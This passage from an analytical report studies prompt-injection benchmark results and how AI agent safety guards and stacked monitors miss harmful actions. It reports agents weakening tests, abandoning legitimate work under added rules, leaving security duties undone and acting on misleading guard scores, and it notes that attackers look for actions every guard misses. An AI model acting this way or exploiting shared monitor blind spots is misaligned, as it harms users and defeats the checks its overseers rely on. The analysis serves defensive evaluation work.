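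One explanation is that Sonnet 5 resists much the same attacks that the probes catch. It resists four-fifths of attack attempts, and most of those that get past it also get past the probes. The invented Model B had the same problem, as it made few attempts but its guard missed most of them. Opus 5 fails against nearly every attack, including many that the probes catch easily. The cards include no test of this explanation, and differences in how the two models respond to a warning could produce the same figures.

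The fallback largely determines these results too. The software passed on about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack came from that group. If the passed-on share is right, nearly nine in ten of those attempts succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack, which would put the model's own attack success rate below about 0.1%. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 saw, and those may have contained weaker attacks, so this isn't evidence that the model would have resisted the others. Testing that would require a run with the fallback switched off.

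For Opus 5, the probes stopped 80% of the tries that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. For Fable 5.1, the number of broken scenarios fell from 38 to 36. The probes therefore offered almost no protection in this test against an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. The 80% figure is the relevant one if the attacker has only one chance. Real attackers are somewhere in between, since repeated tries make detection more likely.

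### Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer to publish results broken down by surface, number of tries and safeguards, as its February card does. For OpenAI's and Google's models, the cards rely on an outside test, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. The benchmark uses attacks from public competitions that worked on many leading models. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying files and triggering unintended payments.

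The version in Anthropic's July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest rate for a non-Anthropic model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. By September the benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0%, and the best competitor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%. Most other models were between 24% and 53%.

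These scores measure different things because, in July, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, the connections that customers use. An endpoint may include guards that the tester can't see. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 3.1% of tries. If its endpoint has a guard that lets through 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the bare model's rate is about 10%. If the endpoint has no guard, the bare model's rate is 3.1%. Hidden guards would make the competitors' models look safer than they are, so this difference in testing can't by itself explain Claude's lead.

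The choice of attacks could work in Claude's favour. People in a competition tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking, so those models do worse on a benchmark built from the results. In July, Anthropic warned that the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable for this reason. In September it reported only models that hadn't been targets in the competitions, which removes the most obvious bias. One smaller mismatch is that Gray Swan didn't test Qwen 3.8 on graphical interfaces, where Fable 5.1 did worst, with an attack success rate of 4.1% within 15 tries, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in other tool use.

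Scores from different months aren't comparable either. Opus 5 went from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and the tests had begun to include fallbacks. The fallbacks may not have caused the increase, since attacks on this benchmark succeeded about equally often whether Fable 5.1 answered (4 of 5,471 runs) or an older model did (1 of 1,653). Fable 5 handed 60% of its runs to an older model, and attacks succeeded no more often in those runs. The Shade results probably differ because the attacks were developed differently. Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, which probably resemble Opus 4.8 more than Fable, while the benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks chosen to work across many companies' models. A fallback can therefore appear to add no risk in one injection test and account for nearly all the failures in another.

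Outsiders may find it harder to trace such effects in future. As its models have grown more capable, Anthropic has begun to require that external evaluations run with its blocking classifiers on. This brings the tests closer to what customers use and keeps a powerful model from running without protection. But the July result for Mythos 5, without fallbacks, made it possible to see how much of Fable 5's weakness in coding came from the system around the model.

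## A guard tested alone and inside a running agent

Anthropic's cards measure safeguards inside a running agent. Developers of other guards often publish a test of the guard alone on recorded actions, which ends with the guard's answer. In a running agent, the model does something else after a block, and the guard has to judge whatever actions that particular model takes. A guard that scores well on recorded actions could therefore add little safety, or even some risk.

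### One guard on 324 actions and 45 tasks

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested the same guard alone and inside a running agent. The guard is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model that receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the action an agent proposes. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and the software blocks actions labelled unrelated or unsafe. Tested alone on 324 actions that people had labelled from the same information, it was right 79.9% of the time, the best result of four guards.

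The system test consists of 45 computer tasks with harmless instructions. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan changed each task's environment so that an easy way to complete it does damage. In one task, the agent must save a presentation under a name that another file on the desktop already has. In another, it must upload a software project that contains a file of secret keys. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original version of every task, so the test measures how careful the agent is more than how capable it is.

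| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 tasks (62.2%) | 28 tasks (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 tasks (37.8%) | 15 tasks (33.3%) |
| Halted after repeated blocks | – | 2 tasks (4.4%) |

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. If the two unsafe runs had changed only by chance, both would have improved a quarter of the time, so 45 tasks can't establish that the guard helped at all. It prevented 2 of 17 unsafe completions, which is compatible with a true share prevented of 1% to 36%. A buyer who expected a guard with 79.9% accuracy to prevent most of the damage would be wrong about tasks like these.

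### Why accuracy fell on the harder runs

The 324 actions come from four sources, and only the last resembles the guard's work in the system test. The 83% in the second row follows from the paper's other figures.

| Source of the actions | To allow | To stop | Guard's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 49 | 0 | 100% |
| Proposals for a different task | 0 | 112 | 83% |
| Proposals meant to be unsafe | 0 | 105 | 84% |
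| Runs of the 45 harder tasks | 31 | 27 | 50% |

On the actions from the harder runs, a guard that allowed everything would have been right 53% of the time. GPT 5.1, which scored only 63.3% overall, was right on 57% of them. It judged four more of these actions correctly than Gemini did, which is too small a difference to show that GPT 5.1 is the better guard for such tasks, but the overall score is no reason to prefer Gemini for them either.

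Readers can reconstruct most of Gemini's answers from the published precision and recall figures, although the paper doesn't do so. Gemini appears to have stopped all 217 proposals in the middle two rows. Its errors there were mix-ups between "unrelated" and "unsafe", which don't affect whether the action runs. On the harder runs, it allowed about 18 of the 21 unsafe actions (86%) and stopped about as many harmless actions as unsafe ones.

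An action that belongs to a different task is easy to spot by comparing it with the instruction. Saving over an existing file looks like what the user asked for, and only the state of the desktop makes it dangerous. The 217 proposals may also have been easy for Gemini because Gemini wrote them. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead the agent also mislead the guard. If so, their misses coincide, and a component test made up mostly of other actions will underestimate how often that happens.

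A guard's score can also change sharply between two component tests. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard called DeAction. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction correctly classified 84% of the paper's own labelled actions but only 58% of the OSGuard actions, and it caught 21% of the unsafe OSGuard actions.

Yet DeAction cut successful attacks by over 90% in a live test. In Ning and colleagues' component test of the guard, 56% of the misaligned actions came from agents that had obeyed malicious instructions. Some of those actions were from RedTeamCUA, the benchmark also used in the live test. The component test therefore covered the kind of failure that occurred in the running agent.

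*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) found similar agreement between recorded and live results for a guard small enough to run on a phone. The guard stopped 76.2% of violations in recorded runs. In a live test of 110 tasks from a different benchmark, it reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, a 77% reduction. With so few attacks, the true reduction could be from about 46% to 95%, so the close match is partly luck.

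### Safety gains from corrupted predictions

A guard can also improve a safety score for reasons unrelated to its judgement. Some guards use a model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied such guards in office workflows and simulated household tasks. The researchers tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs and four as agents in live runs.

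When the agents could consult the predictions but ignore them, their safety scores in the office tasks changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. When the guard could block actions, the scores rose for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In the household tasks, however, only one agent had a larger share of tasks confirmed as both successful and safe when the guard could block actions, and the share fell for the other three. The models also processed about six times as much text in the office tasks with the guard.

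The researchers then corrupted the predictions. The table shows the office results for an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B. The safety score falls with each violation, and the completion score gives credit for finished work. The last column is a new calculation that divides the points lost for violations by the completion score.

| Guard | Safety | Completion | Points lost per 100 points of completion |
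|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 28 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 | 18 |
| Irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 | 16 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 | 72 |

The inverted guard, which labeled risky actions as safe and safe actions as risky for the agent, had the highest safety score in the table. It scored well because it stopped nearly all the work, which left agents few chances to break rules. On the work they did, agents lost more than twice as many points to violations as they did without a guard. With the inverted guard, an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

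The irrelevant-explanation corruption, like three of the other four, left the guard's verdict on the action intact and changed mainly the explanation. The result suggests that for Qwen the block itself produced the gain and the explanation mostly helped the agent finish its task. It doesn't show that the guard would work equally well with random verdicts. The explanation mattered more for Gemini, whose safety and completion scores both fell when the researchers removed it, damaged it or replaced it with irrelevant text.

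A safety score alone therefore can't show whether a guard detects harm or just blocks many actions. It would be better to compare the guard with one that blocks equally often but at random. If the real guard does no better, its choice of which actions to block adds nothing, however accurate it is on recorded actions.

### Guards that did reduce unsafe actions

Other experiments found safety gains that didn't come from agents doing less useful work. In *RAIL Guard*, checking each tool call before it ran and letting the agent revise its plan reduced unsafe calls from 10.6% to 7.1%. Task completion stayed at about 70%, and the false positive rate was 1.7%. A reduction this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.007), but the researchers work for the company that makes the guard.

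The gain depended heavily on the model. The rate of unsafe calls fell by 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 9.6% to 4.0%, but only by 17% for GPT-5.3, from 16.8% to 14.0%. The best type of guard also varied. Checking the tool call worked better for three of the four models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it left 6.8% of calls unsafe, compared with 2.4% for a simpler check of the model's text. As with Anthropic's probes, a single miss rate would hide these differences.

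What a guard adds to the system also depends on the harm it causes:

reduction in harmful runs = harmful runs prevented − harmful runs caused

A component test can at best help estimate the first term, because a recorded run can't change in response to the guard. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) estimated both terms from live runs. AgentGuard adds written rules to a programming agent's instructions, such as not to weaken a test to make faulty code pass. It isn't strictly a guard, since it can't stop an action. Dai and Wang derived 15 of these rules from 461 recorded failures and tried them on 100 other tasks. Each task included one step designed to provoke misconduct, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

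With the rules, runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 207 to 80 of 300, and fully successful runs rose from 65 to 105. Three reviewers then assessed how the rules had affected each run and found 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. In 25 of the adverse cases, the agent only left legitimate work undone. In the other 7, about one for every 18 safety gains, the rules introduced unsafe behaviour, and in 1 of those the agent also left legitimate work undone.

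The reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgement. They also had to judge the rules' effect on a single run, although the same agent can behave differently between runs. The ratio would probably be less favourable in everyday use, because few ordinary tasks contain a trap and there would be fewer gains to offset the losses.

### How a guard can add risk

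The seven runs with new unsafe behaviour are examples of compounding. A guard can also add risk by stopping a task halfway. In the live test by Zhang and colleagues, partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 while fully successful ones fell from 13 to 3. Most of the additional partly successful attacks would probably have succeeded fully without the guard, so the rise isn't new harm in itself. But a half-finished attack can leave changes that cause harm later. Suppose an injected instruction makes the invoice agent save a fraudster's account number in the supplier's record, and the guard blocks only the payment that follows. The next month, the rule layer may approve a payment to that account because the supplier is known.

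Blocking can also end legitimate work. In 58 of the 300 AgentGuard runs, the agent refused or abandoned work it could have completed safely, which never happened without the rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested guards for tool calls. When the guard denied a call without giving a reason, agents often repeated the same call, and only 5.5% of the denied actions later went through in an acceptable form, for instance after the agent had obtained a missing confirmation. When the guard gave a reason, 9.1% did. The other 91% may not all be lost work, since some of those actions may have had no acceptable form.

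A guard's feedback can misdirect the agent. Zhao and colleagues describe a household run in which a guard stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The simulation didn't allow that, and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guard rated the risk at 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

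A mistakenly low risk score can also do harm. In another run, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and cited it as a reason to file. The evaluator recorded an access violation. The agent had already prepared the report and might have filed it anyway, so this case shows how false reassurance could contribute to a violation but doesn't prove that it did.

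Such redirection seems to be uncommon in some settings. In the *RAIL Guard* experiment, agents revised their plans 31 times after a block and never switched to a different unsafe call. With so few revisions, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

### Duties that no action reveals

Most guards judge the actions an agent proposes, so they can't detect when it omits a necessary one. An agent allowed to use a secret key, for example, may leave a copy where others can read it. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such omissions unfulfilled obligations. Of the GLM-5.3 programming runs whose code worked, 80.8% failed the paper's safety tests. Unfulfilled obligations appeared in 56.9% of all these runs and forbidden actions in 30.0%.

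Subtracting the 30.0% from the 80.8% leaves 50.8% of GLM-5.3 runs that were unsafe without any forbidden action, so even a perfect guard against forbidden actions would have missed 63% of the unsafe runs. The same calculation gives 56% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These figures depend on how a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the failures, and some could fit either category. For example, one agent wrote a login function that didn't reject expired sessions, which could count as either omitting a check or writing insecure code.

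The chain rule also misses omissions, because it starts from an attempt at a forbidden action. A guard can even cause an omission. If it halts a run after the agent has copied a key to a temporary file, the agent can't go on to delete the file. A test that counts only forbidden actions would record this as a success for the guard.

Feng and colleagues built a test of guard models alone from 240 recorded runs, in half of which the agent had left duties undone. Three existing guard models found at most 5.6% of these duties. The best general model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49.0%, and ObligationGuard, which the researchers trained for this task, found 57.5%. They then tried six models as guards on 186 live programming tasks. When the agent tried to finish, the guard listed the duties it identified as undone, and the agent could continue working.

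Here the component test predicted the system test well. Guards that found more duties in the recorded runs also helped the agent produce more safe, working solutions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring guards, whose live results were one task apart. Fewer than 1 in 100 random orderings would agree that closely. The agent produced 12 safe, working solutions without a guard and 28 with ObligationGuard. It produced 15 when it was only asked to check its work again, one more than with the weakest guard, so part of the gain may come from interrupting the agent.

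The rates did not carry over as well as the ranking. ObligationGuard found 57.5% of the missing duties in the component test, but in the running agent it made safe only 16 (41%) of the 39 solutions that had worked but were unsafe. Another three of the 39 stopped working, and one solution that had been safe became unsafe. One likely reason is that a solution with several missing duties becomes safe only when the agent fulfills all of them.

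The ranking probably held because in both tests the guards reviewed a real agent's programming run at its end. The tasks came from different benchmarks, so the guards weren't just seeing the same cases again. In OSGuard, by contrast, two-thirds of the labelled actions were proposals unrelated to the user's task, while the damage in the live runs came from actions that served the task.

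## Stacked guards and whether their misses multiply

Many products put several guards in a row so that each can stop some of what the others let through. Multiplying the guards' miss rates gives their joint miss rate only if their misses are unrelated. In that case, a guard that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and another that misses 10.5% would together miss 1.4%. Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it argues that an attack must defeat its two layers independently.

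### Two pairs of guards on the same 560 actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the assumption on 1,119 agent actions, such as commands and configuration changes. Each action is labelled with the verdict a guard should give (allow, warn or block), and only the 560 labelled "block" can count as misses. The stack had one rule layer and four judges. The rule layer, taken from Yang's own tool-call checker AgentTrust, compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every guard gave a verdict on every action, so Yang could identify exactly which actions got past any combination of guards.

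Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, they would both have missed the same 6 or so actions (1.1%), but they shared 29 misses (5.2%), nearly five times as many. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%. If its misses were independent of Opus's, the two would have shared about 8 (1.4%), and Yang found 7 (1.3%).

Opus missed 59 harmful actions. Haiku also missed 29 of these (49%), although it missed only 10.5% of harmful actions overall. The rule layer missed 7 of the 59 (12%), close to its overall rate. The rule layer was therefore a much more useful second check on Opus than Haiku was, even though it was the less accurate guard.

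All six pairs of judges missed the same actions significantly more often than chance would explain, but none of the four pairs of the rule layer with a judge did. Yang attributes this to the difference in mechanism, since the rule layer matches text while the judges interpret it. The rule layer and Opus had only 7 joint misses, so their true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also planned a formal test of whether the rule layer and each judge were close enough to independent, and none of the four pairs passed. The data therefore show that the rule layer's misses overlap with a judge's much less than two judges' misses overlap, but they don't establish independence.

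### Counting equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the guards' own miss rates, which for two guards is the square root of their product. The result is the number of independent guards, each with miss rate g, that would have the measured joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, g is simply 10.5%, and

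n = ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and

n = ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1

Two judges are therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. The rule layer and a judge are equivalent to slightly more than two, because they shared slightly fewer misses than expected by chance.

The lowest possible value of n is not always 1. Two guards overlap completely when the better guard's misses all lie among the other's. The joint miss rate then equals the better guard's miss rate, which gives the floor:

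floor = ln(lowest single miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The floor is 1 for Haiku and Opus, because their miss rates are equal, and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus. It rises as the guards' miss rates move further apart. Yang also tried a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, it would score 1.87, the floor for that pair, even if it stopped nothing that the judge let through. Anyone who reads n without its floor could therefore mistake a useless guard for an almost independent one.

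A high n doesn't make a stack safe either. Two fully independent guards that each miss half of harmful actions would jointly miss 25%, while two judges that each miss 1% and have an n of only 1.3 would jointly miss 0.25%.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang had an additional judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, assess most of the actions, and its four pairs with the original judges had values of n between 1.31 and 1.43. Different companies' models may have learned from much of the same text, so this result doesn't contradict McDermid and colleagues' view that different training data would help.

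### A better rule layer that added nothing

Improving one guard does not always improve the stack. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But when Yang added the rule layer to stacks of three judges, the same harmful actions got through with or without the pack.

With the pack, the rule layer stopped 17 more harmful actions in the part of the data about cloud services and similar systems, but each of the four judges had already stopped all 17. On the same data, the n of the rule layer and Opus fell from 1.75 to 1.61, although they still had only one joint miss. So n can fall even when a guard improves and the stack stays just as safe, because n measures overlap relative to the guards' accuracy.

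The most useful figure for deciding whether to add a guard is the number of harmful actions it would stop that the existing stack lets through. Nineteen actions got past all four judges or went to a human, and adding the rule layer cut that number to two. Even the poor blocklist stopped a few actions that a three-judge stack had let through. The cloud pack is a single example concentrated in one subject area, so other improvements may well add coverage, but it does show that a guard's own score doesn't reliably predict what the guard adds to a stack.

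### When "ask a human" counts as a catch

Besides allowing, warning and blocking, the guards could send an action to a human for review. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than the others. If these referrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was the most accurate judge, but if they count as misses, its miss rate rises to 9.8%, about the same as for other judges. The table shows how this choice affects the stacks' results.

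| Stack | Joint misses of 560, referral counts as a catch | n | Joint misses of 560, referral counts as a miss | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

With a reliable human reviewer, GPT-5.5 and Opus let through about as few harmful actions as the rule layer and Opus, but without one they let through nearly four times as many. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring, each time in favour of the judge that referred most often. The right choice depends on the product. A referral is close to a catch if the owner of the invoice agent reads every query before money leaves, but close to a miss if the agent works at night and the owner approves the morning's list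 without reading it. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show where between these extremes a real office would fall.

A tester also needs to know which model produced each verdict. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, much like the fallbacks in Anthropic's products. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud data but only 32% in the data used to tune the rules. It didn't change the main result here, because the rule layer's misses overlapped little with either model's.

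### Weak rules on unfamiliar actions

The rule layer had an advantage on most of the data. Yang had used 300 of the 1,119 actions to tune the rules. Another 630 were newer, but when one exposed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the action in the set. On both sets, the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions. On the remaining 189, which cover cloud services, databases and similar systems that the rules didn't target, it missed 52.9%.

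This tuning seems to have had little effect on the overlap in the newer set. Before the additions to the rules, the rule layer's pairs with the judges had an n between 1.67 and 1.74, compared with 1.66 to 1.82 afterwards, and one action accounted for the difference. The effect on the stack's usefulness is larger. The rule layer with a judge beat pairs of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the newer set, but that advantage disappeared on the cloud data.

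Yang then tried the guards on risky commands from another team's benchmark. Among the 558 commands that all three Claude judges assessed, the rule layer missed 77% and each judge missed between 60% and 73%, counting referrals as misses. Even if the rule layer's misses were independent of the best judge's, about 46% of the commands would get past both. The misses weren't independent, and their overlap was about halfway between none and complete.

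People or language models wrote all of these actions as test cases, and none came from an attacker trying to get past these guards. A running agent could produce a different mixture of actions, with a different joint miss rate. An attacker who knows the guards would also look for the few actions that every guard misses. An n of about 2 on a fixed set is weak evidence of what that search would find.

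### How difficulty makes misses coincide

Two guards can miss the same harmful actions even if they share no defect, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others.

Suppose that 90% of harmful actions are easy to recognise and that each guard misses 5% of them. The other 10% look like ordinary work, and each guard misses 55% of those. For any particular action the two guards fail independently, as if each rolled its own dice. Then

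single miss rate = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10%

joint miss rate = 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

Multiplying the guards' overall miss rates gives 1%, which is too low because the actions the first guard misses are more likely to be hard. Hard actions make up 10% of all harmful actions but 55% of those the first guard misses, so the second guard misses 32.5% of the harmful actions that reach it instead of 10%.

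In general, let q be the chance that a guard misses a particular action, and let q vary from action to action. If both guards have the same q for each action and fail independently on it, their joint miss rate is the average of q²:

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

The first term on the right is the product that people usually calculate, here 0.01. The second is the variance of the difficulty, here 0.0225. The variance can't be negative, so variation in difficulty can only increase the joint miss rate of such a pair.

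In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied whether programs that separate teams write to the same specification fail independently. In their model, some share of all possible programmers would write a program that fails on a given input. They proved that the programs fail independently only if this share is the same for practically every input.

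The error from multiplying can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which every program handles 99% of the inputs correctly. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time, so multiplication predicts that two programs will fail together 0.0034% of the time. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Multiplying miss rates could therefore be most misleading for very accurate guards, if their few misses concentrate on the same kind of action.

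To explain all the joint misses of Haiku and Opus in Yang's data, difficulty would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with 15 in the example above, so difficulty alone could be enough. Yang estimated how much difficulty actually explained by treating an action as harder when more of the other guards missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which guards Yang included and how referrals counted. A shared defect didn't necessarily cause the rest, since two or three other verdicts are a crude measure of difficulty.

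### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system, all from one specification and without discussing the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on one million further cases.

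Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases.

Some programs shared mistakes. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed from it, the first did too, which is the situation Yang's floor describes. Knight and Leveson also suspected that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, but they did not determine how much each explanation contributed.

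The experiment concerned one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what the two of them did. Redundancy can still help. Littlewood and colleagues point out that three of the programs voting together were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some combinations were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that the particular stack a company installs will be more reliable.

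### When different guards find different things hard

Engineers can try to make the difficult cases differ. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to programs that teams develop by different methods. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances that two different guards miss a given action, then

joint miss rate = E[q₁] × E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)

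The covariance is positive when the guards tend to miss the same actions and negative when one does well where the other does badly. If the second guard in the example above instead missed 11% of the easy actions and 1% of the hard ones, it would still miss 10% overall, but the joint miss rate would fall from 3.25% to 0.55%, below the 1% for independent guards. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that even if the covariance isn't negative, two programs from the same method are the worst case.

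Yang's rule layer probably helps because the covariance between its misses and the judges' is near zero. A pattern can match a dangerous command however innocent the surrounding request looks, whereas a judge may accept the request. A judge can also recognise dangerous commands that no pattern covers. This would also explain why the cloud pack failed, since its new patterns matched commands that the judges already recognised easily. But the explanation rests on one rule layer, and other guards that don't use a language model, such as limits on a tool's permissions, might behave differently.

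Safety engineers often describe shared failures with a beta factor, which Yang defines as the chance that a common cause takes out the other channels too. In a simple version, two equally reliable guards each miss a share p of harmful actions, a share β of those misses affects both at once, and the rest are independent:

joint miss rate = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

For Haiku and Opus, this gives a β of about 0.46. In the invented example with easy and hard actions, it gives 0.27, even though those guards have no common cause of failure. The beta factor can summarise how much two guards overlap, but an engineer can't conclude from a high value that there is a shared defect to repair.

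### Safeguards under an attacker who adapts

Yang tested guards on a fixed set of actions, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) used automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. They tested seven safeguards on a small, older chat model, Vicuna-7B, by trying to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded on 74% of the requests. Five of the safeguards made no clear difference, one lowered the success rate to 65%, and a separate guard model lowered it to 3%.

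Alotaibi and Ahmed then measured whether attacks succeeded on the same requests under different safeguards, using a correlation that is 0 when successes are unrelated and 1 when they coincide completely. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model. These correlations are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because repeated runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and no pair exceeded that figure by a meaningful amount. Allowing for the difficulty of each request reduced the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17, so most of the overlap reflects which answers the chat model gives easily.

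These correlations are not directly comparable with Yang's, because each safeguard faced prompts that the attacker had developed against it. They measure whether the same harmful requests eventually succeed, whereas Yang counted whether one action gets past two guards. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a test in which every safeguard received the same 800 prompts. In that test, two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts.

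A strong guard misses too few requests to show whether its misses are independent of another guard's. The guard model let about 3 of 100 requests through. Another safeguard that lets 74% through would also miss about 2.2 of those 3 if the misses were independent, and all 3 if the overlap were complete. No test of that size can distinguish the two cases. The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were all below about 0.1, but that mostly reflects how few misses it had. Yang had the same problem with the actions used for tuning, where no harmful action got past both the rule layer and any of the judges.

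Better guards miss fewer attacks, so a developer needs many more cases, or harder ones, to find out whether the remaining misses overlap. Harder cases can also change how strong a guard appears. A second kind of attack got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first, with only about a thirtieth of the search effort. An estimate of overlap based on one kind of attack may therefore not apply to another.

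More requests got through a stack of safeguards than separate tests of its parts had suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six weaker safeguards separately and found that all six failed on 47% of requests, which suggested that the same share would get through the assembled stack. When they attacked the stack directly, 57% got through. The best of the six let 65% through alone, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested. On Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, the same calculation predicted 1.3%, but 6.3% got through.

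The full set of seven safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests than expected. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless requests. Together they led to refusals on 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused the model to refuse by itself. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or input, so adding them altered the behaviour that the others acted on. The joint miss rate can't capture this compounding, because it is calculated on the assumption that each guard receives the same input whatever the others do. The study covers only single chat replies from old models, though, so the effects could be quite different in size in a current agent.

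### Shared weaknesses in training

Failures may also coincide earlier, in the methods developers use to make models safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten such methods that each fail with a probability of 10%. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always coincide.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods train a model on feedback from people, from another AI model or from a weaker supervisor, and these three share five of the seven weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to have the goals its developers wanted. Two other methods are debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal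 representations directly. These two share only one weakness, which is that a model may behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations. Dung and Mai find that weakness in six of the seven methods.

They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measured failure rates. Their table lists conditions that could defeat a method, but not how likely those conditions are or how often the method would fail under them. In terms of the difficulty argument, it identifies possible hard cases but doesn't give their q. Two methods that share a weakness might still fail at different times, and a pair that shares only one weakness could be worse than a pair that shares several if that one condition is common.

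On this argument, an agent system's attempt rate and miss rate may be connected. The model that proposes an action and the judge that checks it may both be chat models, which developers commonly train on feedback. If that training left them with similar gaps, the harmful actions the agent still attempts would be the ones its judge is most likely to approve. Yang's test couldn't detect this because the judges didn't assess a particular agent's attempts. To test for it, researchers could record the harmful actions attempted by agents built on several models, then have judges built on the same models assess every action. If judges missed more of the attempts from their own model than from the others, multiplying a separately measured attempt rate by a general miss rate would understate the harm.

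## Blocked actions that hide what the model attempts

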